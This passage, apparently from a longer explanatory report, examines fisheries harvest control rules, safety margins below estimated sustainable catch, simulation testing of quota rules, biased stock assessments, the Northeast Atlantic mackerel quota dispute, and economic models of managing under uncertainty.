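0.4B(1 − B/1,000) = 90

B = 500 ± 158

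If the fleet catches 90 tonnes a year, the stock's growth matches the catch at two stock sizes, about 342 and 658 tonnes. If the stock is above 342 tonnes, it moves towards 658 and stays there. If a few bad breeding years push it below 342, it grows by less than 90 tonnes a year, so the fleet takes more than the stock replaces. The stock shrinks, which reduces its growth further. Starting from 300 tonnes, it loses only 6 tonnes in the first year but 64 in the thirteenth, and the fleet catches the last of it in the fourteenth.

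Suppose the manager instead fixes the rate at 0.15. Starting from a stock of 300 tonnes, the fleet takes 45 tonnes in the first year while the stock grows by 84, for a net gain of 39. The stock reaches about 580 tonnes after ten years and eventually settles at 625, where the yearly catch is about 94 tonnes. The fixed rate gives a larger long-run catch than the fixed quota and lets the stock recover from any size above zero. But catches fall to half their usual level after bad years, when fishing businesses can least afford it.

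This advantage depends on the estimated stock falling when the true stock does. If the true stock falls to 300 tonnes but the estimate stays at 600, a rate of 0.15 still produces a quota of 90 tonnes, and the fixed rate becomes a fixed catch in practice. Something like this happened to northern cod in the 1980s.

Managers also use a third form, constant escapement, in which the fleet leaves a set amount of fish to spawn and catches the rest. Deroba (2009) reviewed comparisons of the three forms and found that their ranking depended on what managers wanted and on whether the analysis included errors in the estimated stock size. For some short-lived species, managers combine constant escapement with a cap on the fishing rate. The cap matters most when the stock is estimated to be large, because estimates of large stocks are usually less certain.

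### Cutting the rate as the stock shrinks

A sloped rule keeps the fishing rate constant while the stock is healthy and lowers it when the stock gets small. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on catches, uses one for most stocks with full assessments. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines the rule using two levels of spawning stock, which is the total weight of the adult fish. Below the lower level, Blim, there is a high risk that the adults will produce too few young. The fishing rate starts to come down at the higher level, MSY Btrigger.

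1. If the spawning stock is at or above the trigger, the fishing rate is F-MSY.
2. If it is between the limit and the trigger, the rate is F-MSY multiplied by the ratio of the spawning stock to the trigger.
3. If that rate would leave the stock below the limit at the end of the year, ICES advises whatever lower catch would bring it back above. If no catch would do so, the advice is zero.

The catch falls faster than the stock under the second step, because a lower rate applies to fewer fish. When the stock is at 80% of the trigger, the rate is 80% of F-MSY and the catch is roughly 64% of what it would be at the trigger.

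The trigger is meant to mark the low end of the sizes that a stock normally passes through when fleets fish it at F-MSY. ICES takes the fifth percentile of that range. Few stocks have been at F-MSY long enough to show what the range is, so ICES usually falls back on a second precautionary size, Bpa, which it gets by adding a margin to the limit. ICES's advice for northern hake shows the calculation:

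Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

The limit is 61,563 tonnes of spawning females and σ is 0.147, which gives a stock size of 78,405 tonnes. The formula has the same form as P*, but its quantile is positive, so the margin raises the stock size managers want to see instead of lowering the catch they allow. Because 5% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.645, a stock estimated at exactly 78,405 tonnes has a 5% chance of actually being below the limit. If the estimate fell to 70,000 tonnes, the rule would lower the fishing rate from 0.24 to about 0.21.

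The table below compares the other two rules with a sloped rule that has a full rate of 0.2 and a trigger of 400 tonnes, all applied to the Schaefer stock. All figures are in tonnes, and the last three columns are yearly catches.

| Stock | Yearly growth | Fixed catch of 90 | Fixed rate of 0.15 | Sloped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 96 | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| 400 | 96 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| 300 | 84 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
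| 200 | 64 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 36 | 90 | 15 | 5 |

The sloped rule allows the full 100 tonnes a year in the long run, at a stock of 500, and takes less than the fixed rate once the stock is below 300. Managers who know the stock size can therefore hold back mainly in years when the stock is low. But if an assessment misses a decline, the rule won't trigger a cut, so it has the same weakness as a fixed rate.

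The stock size at which the slope starts affects how risk is divided between the stock and the fishery. Guidance from Fisheries and Oceans Canada compares several starting points. Starting the cuts at a larger stock size reduces the danger to the stock and lets it grow more, while starting them later gives larger and steadier catches but is worse for the stock. The guidance also illustrates applying the margin to the rule's input, by lowering the estimated state of the stock before putting it into the rule.

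The Mid-Atlantic council combined a slope with the P* formula by lowering P* as a stock shrank. Under its 2011 policy, P* was 0.40 for a typical stock at or above its target size and fell to zero at a tenth of the target. At 55% of the target, P* would be about 0.20. With the default CV of 100%, that would set the catch limit 50% below the overfishing limit, which is already lower because there are fewer fish.

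### The 5% condition

ICES also requires that the F-MSY it uses create no more than a 5% chance, over the long term, that the spawning stock falls below Blim, even if a higher rate would give the largest average catch. To check this, analysts simulate the stock many times with random variation in breeding and count how often it drops below Blim. If it does so too often, they lower the rate.

This 5% and the American 40% are the chances of different events, so the gap doesn't mean that Europeans are eight times as cautious. P* is the chance that one year's catch exceeds the overfishing limit by any amount, and a small excess in a single year rarely does lasting harm. The ICES figure is the chance of something much worse, the stock becoming too small to replace itself reliably. A fishery could exceed its overfishing limit in four years out of ten and still never come near Blim.

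European Union law has a similar condition. The Baltic plan, quoted in Stockholm University's *Weakening the management of Baltic fisheries* (2024), requires ministers to set quotas so that the spawning stock has "less than a 5 % probability" of falling below Blim. The North Sea and western waters plans have the same provision. Stockholm University's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the provision is a last safeguard against collapse, and that ministers must apply it to the state of the stock a year ahead, after fleets have caught the whole quota.

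That is a harder test than the one in ICES's simulations, which average over many years and many possible states of the stock. A fishing rate can pass the long-term test even when the stock is so low that next year's risk is well above 5%. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)* points out that some of ICES's advice sheets show this. With the hake figures, even a zero quota would fail if the forecast for next year without fishing were below 78,405 tonnes.

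Governments dislike the rule partly for that reason. According to a Council of the European Union document, the plans caused difficulties in the 2024 quota negotiations, when the problem affected more stocks than before, and many member states asked for changes. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal to amend the plans, but in June 2026 fisheries ministers still wanted to scrap the 5% rule.

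The 5% test is also only as reliable as the simulation used to apply it. Most ICES reference points come from a program called EQSIM, which simplifies the assessment and the delay between collecting data and setting a quota. In *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) recalculated the risk for four stocks with a simulation that included the delay. For three of them, the fishing rate that had passed the 5% test now failed it.

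### One rate for two possible stocks

A rule must also account for uncertainty about how productive a stock is. Ianelli (2026), in *Risk‑calibrated harvest control rules for applied fisheries under productivity shifts*, simulated a stock resembling pollock under two assumptions about how well it keeps producing young when adults are scarce. F-MSY, the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, was 0.35 in the less productive version and 1.28 in the more productive one.

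Ianelli used a single sloped rule for both versions. The full rate applies while the stock is above 40% of its unfished size, and below that the rate falls in a straight line to zero at 5%. Ianelli then searched for the full rate at which the stock's chance of ending a simulation below 20% of its unfished size averaged 5% across the two versions, and found it to be 0.596.

That average combines an 8% chance in the less productive version with a 2% chance in the more productive one. If the stock is the less productive kind, managers would be taking a higher risk than they had agreed to. The full rate would be 1.7 times F-MSY, and only the slope would reduce it. They could require the risk to stay under 5% in both versions, but that would mean a lower rate and, if the stock turned out to be productive, a smaller catch. Giving the versions equal weight was also a choice, and someone who thought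 the less productive one more likely would arrive at a lower rate.

Ianelli's simulated managers always know exactly how many fish there are, so the figure of 0.596 doesn't account for errors in the assessment. Ianelli recommends testing the rule next in a full management strategy evaluation, which simulates the assessment and its errors along with the fish.

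## What did the safety margin cost, and did it protect fish stocks?

Scientists can't run the same fishery both with and without a safety margin, so much of what they know about the cost of a margin comes from simulations. The usual method, management strategy evaluation, simulates decades of surveys, assessments, quotas and catches on an invented stock. Because scientists invented the stock, they know its true size at every step and can count how often a quota rule led to overfishing. Records of real stocks are messier and less reassuring than the simulations.

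### Testing a rule on invented fish

South Africa used the method to set its sardine quota. Butterworth and Punt explain that the recommended catch was 13.75% of the adult stock, as measured by an annual survey that detects fish by sound, and that it could not change by more than 25% from one year to the next. To choose those figures, scientists simulated ten to twenty years of fishing under different percentages and compared the size of the catches, how much the catches varied and how often the stock became dangerously small.

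Each simulated year follows the same steps:

1. An operating model, which stands in for the real sea, keeps track of the true number of fish of every age.
2. The operating model generates survey and catch data, with realistic errors.
3. A simulated assessment estimates the stock from those data alone.
4. A harvest control rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. A simulated fleet takes its catch from the true stock, young fish arrive, and the next year begins.

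A quota that is too high one year reduces the stock that the next year's survey measures. A good rule corrects the mistake by lowering the quota once surveys show the damage.

Scientists deliberately include errors when they test a quota rule. The traditional approach relies on the single best assessment of the stock, but these tests also run the rule on several other plausible versions of it. Butterworth and Punt list three kinds of error to include: wrong assumptions about how the fish live and breed, data that misrepresent the stock, and catches that differ from the quota. In the sardine case, scientists checked that the rule would still work if the acoustic survey was badly calibrated.

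The test covers only the errors that someone thought to include. Butterworth and Punt concede that one can always imagine a stock on which even a good rule fails. Scientists have to judge how plausible each such stock is, because guarding against a very unlikely one gives up catch for little benefit.

### Smaller catches now, similar catches later

A margin reduces the catch at once, but in the long run a smaller share of a larger stock can yield nearly as much.

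The Schaefer stock from the earlier examples, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, shows how small the long-run cost can be. If a fleet fishes at a fraction 1 − m of F-MSY, the formula for the long-run catch gives

(1 − m)(1 + m) = 1 − m²

as a share of MSY. A margin of 9% therefore costs 0.8% of the long-run catch, and a margin of 19% costs 3.6%. The loss grows with the square of the margin, so a 50% margin costs a quarter of the catch.

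The early loss is larger because the stock needs time to grow. Suppose a stock of 500 tonnes yields 100 tonnes a year, and the manager cuts the fishing rate by 19%. The catch drops to 81 tonnes in the first year, recovers to 90 by the fifth and eventually settles at 96. The fleet loses 69 tonnes over those five years, about two-thirds of a year's catch before the cut.

The comparison favours restraint more strongly when the stock is depleted. In the next table, the same stock starts at 200 tonnes. One manager fishes at a fixed rate of 0.2, and the other uses the sloped rule from the previous section, which lowers the rate in proportion to the stock when it is below 400 tonnes. All figures are in tonnes.

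| Year | Stock, fixed rate | Catch, fixed rate | Stock, sloped rule | Catch, sloped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 249 | 50 | 288 | 41 |
| 5 | 299 | 60 | 363 | 66 |
| 7 | 345 | 69 | 409 | 82 |
| 9 | 386 | 77 | 437 | 87 |

The sloped rule halves the first year's catch, but by the fifth year it yields more than the fixed rate. It also brings the stock back above 400 tonnes three years sooner. A boat owner with a loan to repay in the second year might still prefer the fixed rate. The example assumes both managers know the size of the stock.

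Management strategy evaluations drop that assumption. In *Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries*, Wiedenmann (2019) tested eight rules for the Mid-Atlantic council, using models of scup, summer flounder and butterfish. The rules differed in the highest risk they allowed and in how quickly they lowered it as a stock shrank.

*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) compares more than 80 precautionary rules on three overexploited stocks with contrasting life histories. Some of the rules subtract a margin that grows with scientific uncertainty, and others cut fishing when the stock falls below a set size. Both methods reduced the risk of overfishing as well as the expected catch. The size of the trade-off depended on the species, the rule and the amount of uncertainty, and some combinations of the two methods gave a better balance than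 others. Under the Schaefer formula, the loss in catch grows with the square of the margin, so it is negligible for mild rules and serious for severe ones, which may be one reason the choice of rule matters so much.

In 2010, Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, named the flat top of this curve "pretty good yield", meaning any sustainable catch of at least 80% of the maximum. He found that stocks generally provide it when they are between about 20% and 50% of their unfished size. The Schaefer curve gives at least as much leeway, since any fishing rate from 55% to 145% of F-MSY yields at least 80% of the maximum.

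The two ends of that range give the same catch, so a manager under pressure could use the flat curve to defend fishing harder. But the stock would be about 724 tonnes at the low rate and 276 at the high one. At the high rate, consistently overestimating the stock by 38% is enough to raise the true fishing rate to 0.4, at which this stock dies out. At the low rate, the estimate would have to be 3.6 times the true stock to have the same effect.

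### When young fish stop arriving

A safety margin limits the damage from fishing, but a stock can also shrink because too few young fish survive. In *Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty*, Zahner, Goethel and colleagues tested ten strategies for Alaska sablefish. They simulated each strategy 200 times over 75 years under each of three assumptions about how many young fish join the stock. In the harshest, about 4.7 million join each year for the first 20 years, which is the lowest estimate for any year since 1960. The average is 25.8 million.

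No strategy prevented the stock from declining. Zahner and colleagues assumed a death rate of 0.11 a year from causes other than fishing. At that rate, only about 11% of the fish alive at the start would still be alive after 20 years with no fishing at all, and the young fish replacing them would arrive at less than a fifth of the normal rate. Even a quota of zero would therefore only slow the decline.

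Still, the strategies that fished much less kept the stock larger and left more old fish in it. Caps on the total catch also kept the stock larger, and produced moderate, steady catches. Limits on how much the quota could change from year to year did little good in the long run and increased the risk during the crash, although they slightly sped up recovery. Butterworth and Punt had explained this danger in 2001, noting that a quota has to start smaller if it can only fall slowly.

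A cap may also cost the industry less than the lost tonnage suggests. After 2014, unusually many young sablefish survived, and the recommended catch rose by 325%. The extra fish saturated the market, and prices fell steeply.

The simulated assessment in this study used nearly the same model as the simulated stock, an advantage real assessments don't have. Natural deaths also stayed constant in the simulations. In the northern cod collapse, the assessments were badly wrong and natural deaths probably rose sharply, so a rule that does well in these simulations could do worse at sea.

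### Have managed stocks recovered?

Hilborn and colleagues argued in 2020 that intensive management works. They collected assessments of stocks that provide about half of the world's reported marine catch. They found that, on average, these stocks were growing and had reached the sizes managers aim for. Regions with less developed management had fishing rates about three times as high and stocks about half as large.

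That comparison supports fisheries management as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of safety margins from the effects of surveys, enforcement, closed areas and smaller fleets. Countries that manage their fisheries intensively also tend to be richer, with other jobs for people who leave fishing. And the evidence for recovery comes from stock assessments, so any bias in them carries over into the conclusion.

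Edgar and colleagues dispute the recovery on that ground. When they compared older and newer assessments, they also found what they call phantom recoveries. The overestimate was concentrated in the last years of each assessment, the years managers care about most. Estimates for earlier years were more accurate, so a stock that had stayed flat appeared to be rising. When the next assessment came out, the rise disappeared from those years and a new one appeared at the end of the updated series.

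Assessments made more than eight years before the newest ones put the average stock in 2007 at 0.48 of its historical peak, while the newest put it at roughly 0.35. Froese and Pauly suggest that such phantom recoveries may have led to wrong conclusions in several prominent studies, including the one by Hilborn and colleagues.

But the same data contain a recovery. In 1980, the average stock in the newest assessments was at 0.50 of its peak. It fell to 0.35 in 2006 and then rose to 0.47 in 2017. Healthy stocks account for the rise, while overfished stocks stayed low on average. The 2017 figure comes from the end of the series, where errors are largest, so later assessments could revise it down. Edgar and colleagues also sorted the stocks by their final estimates, which makes some rise among the healthy stocks likely even if the errors in those estimates are random.

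Most likely, many managed stocks grew after 2006, though later than managers believed at the time, and the worst-off stocks mostly did not. Froese and Pauly also cite a 2024 report by the UN's FAO, in which the share of overfished stocks worldwide was still increasing. Well-managed fisheries could still be recovering, because the FAO's count includes many that are poorly managed.

In a news story republished by Saving Seafood (2024), Hilborn responded that a lot of what Edgar and colleagues asked for was "already in place" and that many managers already look back at past trends. In New England, for example, most assessments of groundfish such as cod and haddock show inconsistencies of this sort, and the regional council began a review of its harvest rules, using simulations to look for rules that would perform better (Gulf of Maine Research Institute, 2021).

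Checking assessments for bias hasn't solved the problem, though. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

### A twofold error and a 9% margin

As the previous section showed, the average overstatement of 11.5% is enough to cancel a 9% margin. More troublingly, the overstatement was much larger for collapsed stocks. In the model that Edgar and colleagues fitted, estimates of these stocks' size relative to their historical peak fell by half with 14 years of hindsight, while those for healthy stocks rose by 23%.

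If the estimated overfishing limit for a collapsed stock is too high by the same factor of two, a 9% cut still leaves the allowed catch 83% above the true limit. With σ at 0.36, the chance of overfishing would then be about 95%, not the 40% the council thought it had accepted. For a healthy stock, the estimated limit would be about 19% too low before the margin was subtracted, and the allowed catch would end up 26% below the true limit. The same margin is therefore far too small for collapsed stocks and larger than necessary for healthy ones.

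A sloped rule can make an overestimate more harmful. Suppose the Schaefer stock's true size is 200 tonnes. The sloped rule should allow a catch of 20 tonnes, which would let the stock grow by 44. If the estimate is 400 tonnes, the rule applies its full rate of 0.2 and allows a catch of 80 tonnes. The stock grows by only 64 tonnes before fishing, so it shrinks by 16. Doubling the estimate quadruples the catch because the fishing rate also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

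Froese and Pauly blame the models, which they think overestimate how productive a stock is when it is small. When a model's results are in strong doubt, they want managers to use the lower confidence limit instead of the central estimate. With σ at 0.36 and a 95% interval, this would cut the catch by 51%, about enough to offset a twofold overestimate. If the stock were healthy and scientists had estimated it correctly, the same cut would reduce the long-run catch by about a quarter.

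A uniform margin of that size would be expensive. Edgar and colleagues found that assessments overstated stocks more when the stocks were depleted or the seas were warming quickly, and less when the assessments had long series of data. These findings suggest an extra cut for depleted stocks with short records, which would cost less than halving every quota. Those stocks are hard to identify in time, because an assessment that overstates the size of a collapsed stock also makes it look less depleted.

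### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

Safety margins can also disappear after scientists give their advice. US law bars regional councils from setting catch limits above scientific advice, but nobody can impose such a rule on a stock that several independent governments share.

In the early 2000s, mackerel moved north in search of colder water and reached Iceland, where they had been almost unknown. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, and the Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The countries already fishing the stock couldn't agree with the newcomers on how to divide it. Since 2010 there has been no quota that all of them accept, and their separate quotas have added up to more than scientists advised.

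Mackerel catches have exceeded ICES's advice by 39% on average since 2010, according to its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). To offset an overrun of that size, scientists would have to advise a catch 28% below the true limit. If governments knew the advice had been lowered for this reason, they might exceed it by even more.

The overruns explain only part of the stock's decline. The spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to about 3 million in 2025, according to ICES estimates in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026). Catches above the advice totalled about 2.9 million tonnes from 2014 to 2024. Some of those fish would have grown and bred, so the overruns may have reduced the stock by more than that. But the advised catches were also large,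 and ICES reports that the stock has recently produced few young.

For 2025, ICES advised a catch of at most 576,958 tonnes, but governments declared quotas totalling 760,714 tonnes. In September 2025, ICES estimated that the spawning stock had fallen below its limit, Blim. It advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than its advice for 2025, and calculated the risk at several other catches.

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
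|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 | 50% |
| 299,010 | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143 | 79% |

The stock was already so low that even stopping all fishing could not have brought the risk down to 5%. ICES chose the catch that gave the stock a 50% chance of recovering above the limit.

In December 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above ICES's advice. That total came from ICES's own table, where it is the catch given by the sloped rule before its final step, which cuts the catch further if the stock would otherwise stay below the limit. The four governments in effect left out that step.

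They had some scientific support. PelAC (2026), a stakeholder council that advises on mackerel and similar fish, explains that ICES's working group had assumed young fish would arrive at the average rate since 2014, which would have led to advice of 299,010 tonnes. A second ICES group, which drafts the final advice, used only the years since 2017, when fewer young fish had arrived, and so lowered the advice to 174,357 tonnes. ICES acknowledges that its forecast is sensitive to such choices, because more than 40% of the spawning stock forecast for 2027 consisted of young fish whose numbers it had to assume.

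For a single year, the higher quota added only seven percentage points to the risk. But the agreed total did not cap everyone's catch. The text of the deal, in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, gives the four parties 79.45% of the total, leaving about 61,000 tonnes for everyone else. Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The claims therefore exceeded the agreed total even before counting the European Union or Greenland.

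The EU at first followed ICES's advice when it set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 (European Commission, 2025). It also warned that the four-party deal could worsen the state of the stock (WeAreAquaculture, *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*). But on 30 March 2026, its member states adopted the same smaller cut as the others because they had failed to agree on a deeper one with the other parties (Agence Europe, *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic*, 2026). If one party had held back alone, it would have left more fish for its competitors, with no guarantee that the stock would recover.

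In September 2026, ICES doubled its advised catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates" the decision on the 2026 quota (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

The evidence doesn't show that the lower quota protected the stock. ICES had forecast a 2026 spawning stock of 2.73 million tonnes with the higher quota and 2.75 million with the lower one, so the choice barely mattered to the forecast. Both forecasts turned out to be too low. The higher quota also had a 43% chance of leaving the stock above the limit in 2027, so a good result would be little evidence that the risk was sensible.

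The governments have a reasonable complaint about how abruptly the advice changes. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, reports that the stock is now just above the critical limit, which strongly affects the recommended quota. A rule with a hard limit protects a depleted stock, but near the limit a small revision to the stock estimate can halve or double the recommended quota. Such changes make it hard for fishing companies to plan and give politicians an easy reason to dismiss the advice.

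The new advice is still 11% below the catch expected for 2026. That implies a 2026 catch of roughly 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised. In their December agreement, the four governments asked ICES to run a management strategy evaluation for mackerel, including scenarios in which catches are consistently 10%, 20% and 30% above the advice, all smaller than the average overrun since 2010.

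## When does uncertainty justify aiming below the estimated best?

Estimates can be too low as well as too high, so the possibility of error, which managers usually cite to defend a safety margin, does not justify one by itself. A manager who holds back from a productive stock gives up catch unnecessarily. The Schaefer model shows when the losses from fishing too little and fishing too much roughly balance.

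### One stock, two possible growth rates

Take a stock with K = 1,000 tonnes whose growth rate r is either 0.25 or 0.55, each equally likely. The average r is 0.4, so a manager who relied on the average would fish at 0.2. As long as both possible stocks survive, the expected long-run catch is the average of what they would yield:

½FK(1 − F/0.25) + ½FK(1 − F/0.55)

This peaks at a fishing rate of about 0.17, where the expected catch is 86 tonnes a year. At 0.2 it is 84.

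The lower rate does better because mistakes cost more on a slow stock. As before, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal rate, r/2. In tonnes a year, it is

(K/r)(F − r/2)²

which is larger when r is small. The best compromise is therefore closer to the slow stock's ideal rate of 0.125 than to the fast stock's 0.275. Uncertainty alone does justify some restraint here, but it amounts to a 14% cut in the fishing rate and gains about 2 tonnes a year.

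With more uncertainty, the argument for restraint no longer holds. Once the fishing rate reaches the lower r, the slow stock dies out, and the manager may as well choose the best rate for the fast one. In the next table, the average r is always 0.4, and catches are in tonnes a year.

| Possible values of r | Best rate that keeps both stocks alive | Expected catch | Best rate for the fast stock alone | Expected catch |
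|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.55 | 0.17 | 86 | 0.275 | 69 |
| 0.20 or 0.60 | 0.15 | 75 | 0.30 | 75 |
| 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.12 | 61 | 0.325 | 81 |

If r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, a cautious rate of 0.15 and a reckless rate of 0.3 have the same expected catch, 75 tonnes. The cautious rate yields 37.5 tonnes from the slow stock or 112.5 from the fast one, and the reckless rate yields nothing or 150. As in the earlier example of two mixed populations, a rate of 0.2, based on the average r, has an expected catch of only 67 tonnes. If r is instead equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.65, the reckless rate has the higher expected catch. A manager who cares only about the expected long-run catch would then accept an even chance of destroying the stock.

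### The cost of a collapse and the value of finding out

Most people would reject that gamble because they think a collapse is worse than the lost catch. Suppose the manager counts a collapse as an extra loss of L tonnes a year. When r may be either 0.2 or 0.6, the two options are otherwise tied, so any positive L favours caution. When r may be either 0.15 or 0.65, L has to be more than about 41 tonnes to favour caution, which exceeds the 37.5 tonnes a year that the slow stock could yield at most. Someone who wants firm restraint in that case needs other reasons, such as the towns that depend on the fishery or the animals that eat the fish.

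A small penalty for crashing a stock may not be enough to justify fishing below the estimated best rate. In the hardest fishery that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simulated, the manager lost reward whenever a stock crashed. A large share of the runs at the best constant fishing rate still ended in a crash, but lower rates brought less reward on average.

Losses can also be asymmetric when no one expects a collapse, because only fishing above F-MSY puts the stock at risk, as *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* points out. Suppose each tonne caught above the true limit costs a, and each tonne left uncaught below it costs b. Adding a tonne to the quota is worthwhile until the chance of exceeding the limit reaches

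b/(a + b)

This gives a way to interpret P*, the accepted probability of exceeding the overfishing limit. A council that sets P* at 0.40 acts as if a tonne of overfishing is 1.5 times as bad as a tonne of forgone catch. At 0.20 the ratio is four. The formula treats every excess tonne as equally harmful, so it understates the harm of a large overrun.

The other reason for restraint is that the manager may learn what r is. A manager who knew that r was 0.2 would fish at 0.1 and catch 50 tonnes a year, and one who knew it was 0.6 would fish at 0.3 and catch 150, for an average of 100. Knowing r would therefore add 25 tonnes a year to the average catch, provided the stock is still there. Starting from 500 tonnes, the slow stock would grow by 50 tonnes in a year and the fast one by 150, so after a year the two possibilities are 100 tonnes apart whether the fleet fishes at 0.15 or 0.3. Fishing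 harder depletes the stock without widening that gap. If the manager needs five years to recognize a slow stock, about 405 tonnes remain after fishing at the cautious rate of 0.15, and about 198 after fishing at 0.3.

### Which kinds of uncertainty change the best rule

These examples hold the fishing rate constant. Economists have also studied managers who can set a new quota every year, and have reached different answers depending on what the manager doesn't know.

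Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, considered a manager who knows the current stock exactly but can't predict next year's growth. If the fleet leaves s tonnes in the sea, next year's stock is f(s) multiplied by a random number that averages one. Reed proved that the best policy is constant escapement, with the same s every year. Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, give the condition for the best amount, s*, when the aim is to maximize discounted catch:

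f′(s*) = 1/ρ

Here ρ is the discount factor, the value today of a tonne caught next year. The fleet should leave fish in the sea until leaving one more tonne would add only enough to next year's stock to be worth one tonne caught today. This condition does not include the size of the random swings, so unpredictable growth alone is no reason to leave more fish. After a bad year, the manager sees the smaller stock and stops fishing until it recovers.

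That reasoning fails if the manager can't measure the stock accurately. Clark and Kirkwood, in *On uncertain renewable resource stocks* (1986), assumed that the manager knows how many fish the fleet left last year but must set the quota before knowing how many there are now. Under that assumption, constant escapement is no longer best, and for some stock estimates the best policy is less cautious than Reed's. If the estimate is just below the level at which Reed would close the fishery, the true stock may well be above it, so a small quota has a positive expected value.

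The biologists Roughgarden and Smith (1996) were more cautious. They considered unpredictable growth together with errors in the stock estimate and the catch, and recommended keeping the stock at three-quarters of K, well above the half that gives MSY in the Schaefer model. But they compared only constant targets. In *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (2004), Sethi, Costello and colleagues included the same three kinds of error and searched for the best rule of any shape that uses only the latest survey. They simulated a stock with r = 1 and K = 100, and called an error large if it could reach 50% in either direction. The table gives the discounted profit over 50 years, with the chance of extinction in brackets.

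| Large errors in | Best rule | Best constant escapement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no uncertainty) | 506 (0%) | 506 (0%) |
| Growth | 502 (0%) | 500 (0%) |
| Size of the catch | 490 (0%) | 490 (0%) |
| Stock estimate | 439 (0%) | 417 (2%) |
| All three | 433 (0%) | 306 (57%) |

A poor stock estimate changes the best rule, while large errors in growth or in the catch hardly matter on their own. When all three errors are large, the best rule closes the fishery if the survey shows less than about a third of K. Above that level, it leaves 30% to 40% of each additional measured tonne in the sea. The best constant target, 69% of K, does far worse because it sets the catch as if high readings were accurate. If K is 100 and the survey shows 200, the constant target allows a catch of 131. The true stock in this model cannot exceed 150, so a fleet that overshoots by 15% takes every fish.

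Roughgarden and Smith's target of three-quarters of K reduces the chance of extinction only to 43%, with a profit of 299. So leaving more fish regardless of the survey estimate helps much less than leaving more when the estimate is high. However, Sethi and colleagues assume that the manager knows how large the errors can be, while real managers have to guess.

*Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez, 2024) drops the assumption that the manager's model is right. It uses robust control, which looks for the rule that does best under the worst model within a set distance of the manager's own. In that worst case, bad years for young fish cluster more than the manager's data suggest. The paper proves that a constant fishing rate isn't robust, and that greater doubt about the model calls for a steeper cut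 as the stock shrinks. If the true variation in young fish is three times what the manager perceives, the fishing rate should fall by 20% when the stock is 10% below its target and reach zero at half the target. The ICES rule cuts the rate by only 10% when the stock is 10% below its trigger.

Some of that caution comes from the model's assumptions. Its managers accept at most a set risk, such as 5%, that the stock falls below a limit, and they dislike any departure from their targets. The factor of three also comes from a statistical convention rather than from fish data.

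Sethi and colleagues find that a poor stock estimate lowers the stock level at which the fishery should close, while Da-Rocha and colleagues find that doubt about the model raises it. The two papers start from different rules and both arrive at a sloped rule, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Sethi and colleagues start from constant escapement, which closes the fishery below 47.5% of K when there is no uncertainty. Errors in the stock estimate lower that threshold to about a third of K. Da-Rocha and colleagues start from a constant fishing rate, which never closes the fishery, and end with a rule that closes it at half the target stock, or 25% of K if the target is the Schaefer model's B-MSY.

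A manager may also be unsure how growth slows as a stock fills up. In the Beverton-Holt model it slows gradually, while in the hockey-stick model the stock grows at its full rate until it reaches carrying capacity, K. Take a stock that multiplies by 1.5 a year when it is small. With no discounting, the best target is to leave 45% of K in the sea under Beverton-Holt and 67% under the hockey-stick model. If K is 1,000 tonnes, the higher target yields 83 tonnes a year under Beverton-Holt and 333 under the hockey-stick model, while the lower target yields 101 and 225. If both models are equally likely, the higher target averages 208 tonnes a year and the lower one 163, so leaving more fish increases the expected catch even though neither target endangers the stock.

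Data are rarely enough to choose between the models. Cattoni and colleagues fitted these two and a third to records of 284 stocks, and one model got at least 95% of the support in only about 5% of cases. The worked example is favourable to restraint, though, because it gives both models the same K and growth rate. When fitted to real data, the hockey-stick often produces lower values for both, which can lower its target in tonnes.

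Disliking risk doesn't reliably lead to restraint either. Fish left in the sea are a risky investment, and an owner who dislikes risk may prefer to catch them and put the money somewhere safe. Kelsall, Quaas and Quérou (2023), in *Risk aversion in renewable resource harvesting*, calculated that a strongly risk-averse owner of the Baltic cod fishery would leave just over half as many fish as an owner who faced no risk. Kapaun and Quaas (2012), in *Does the optimal size of a fish stock increase with environmental uncertainties?*, found that uncertainty could make the best stock larger or smaller. *Model experiment on optimal size of a fish stock with environmental uncertainties*, the summary published with their data, reports that strong enough risk aversion made the best stock larger for Baltic cod and North Sea herring.

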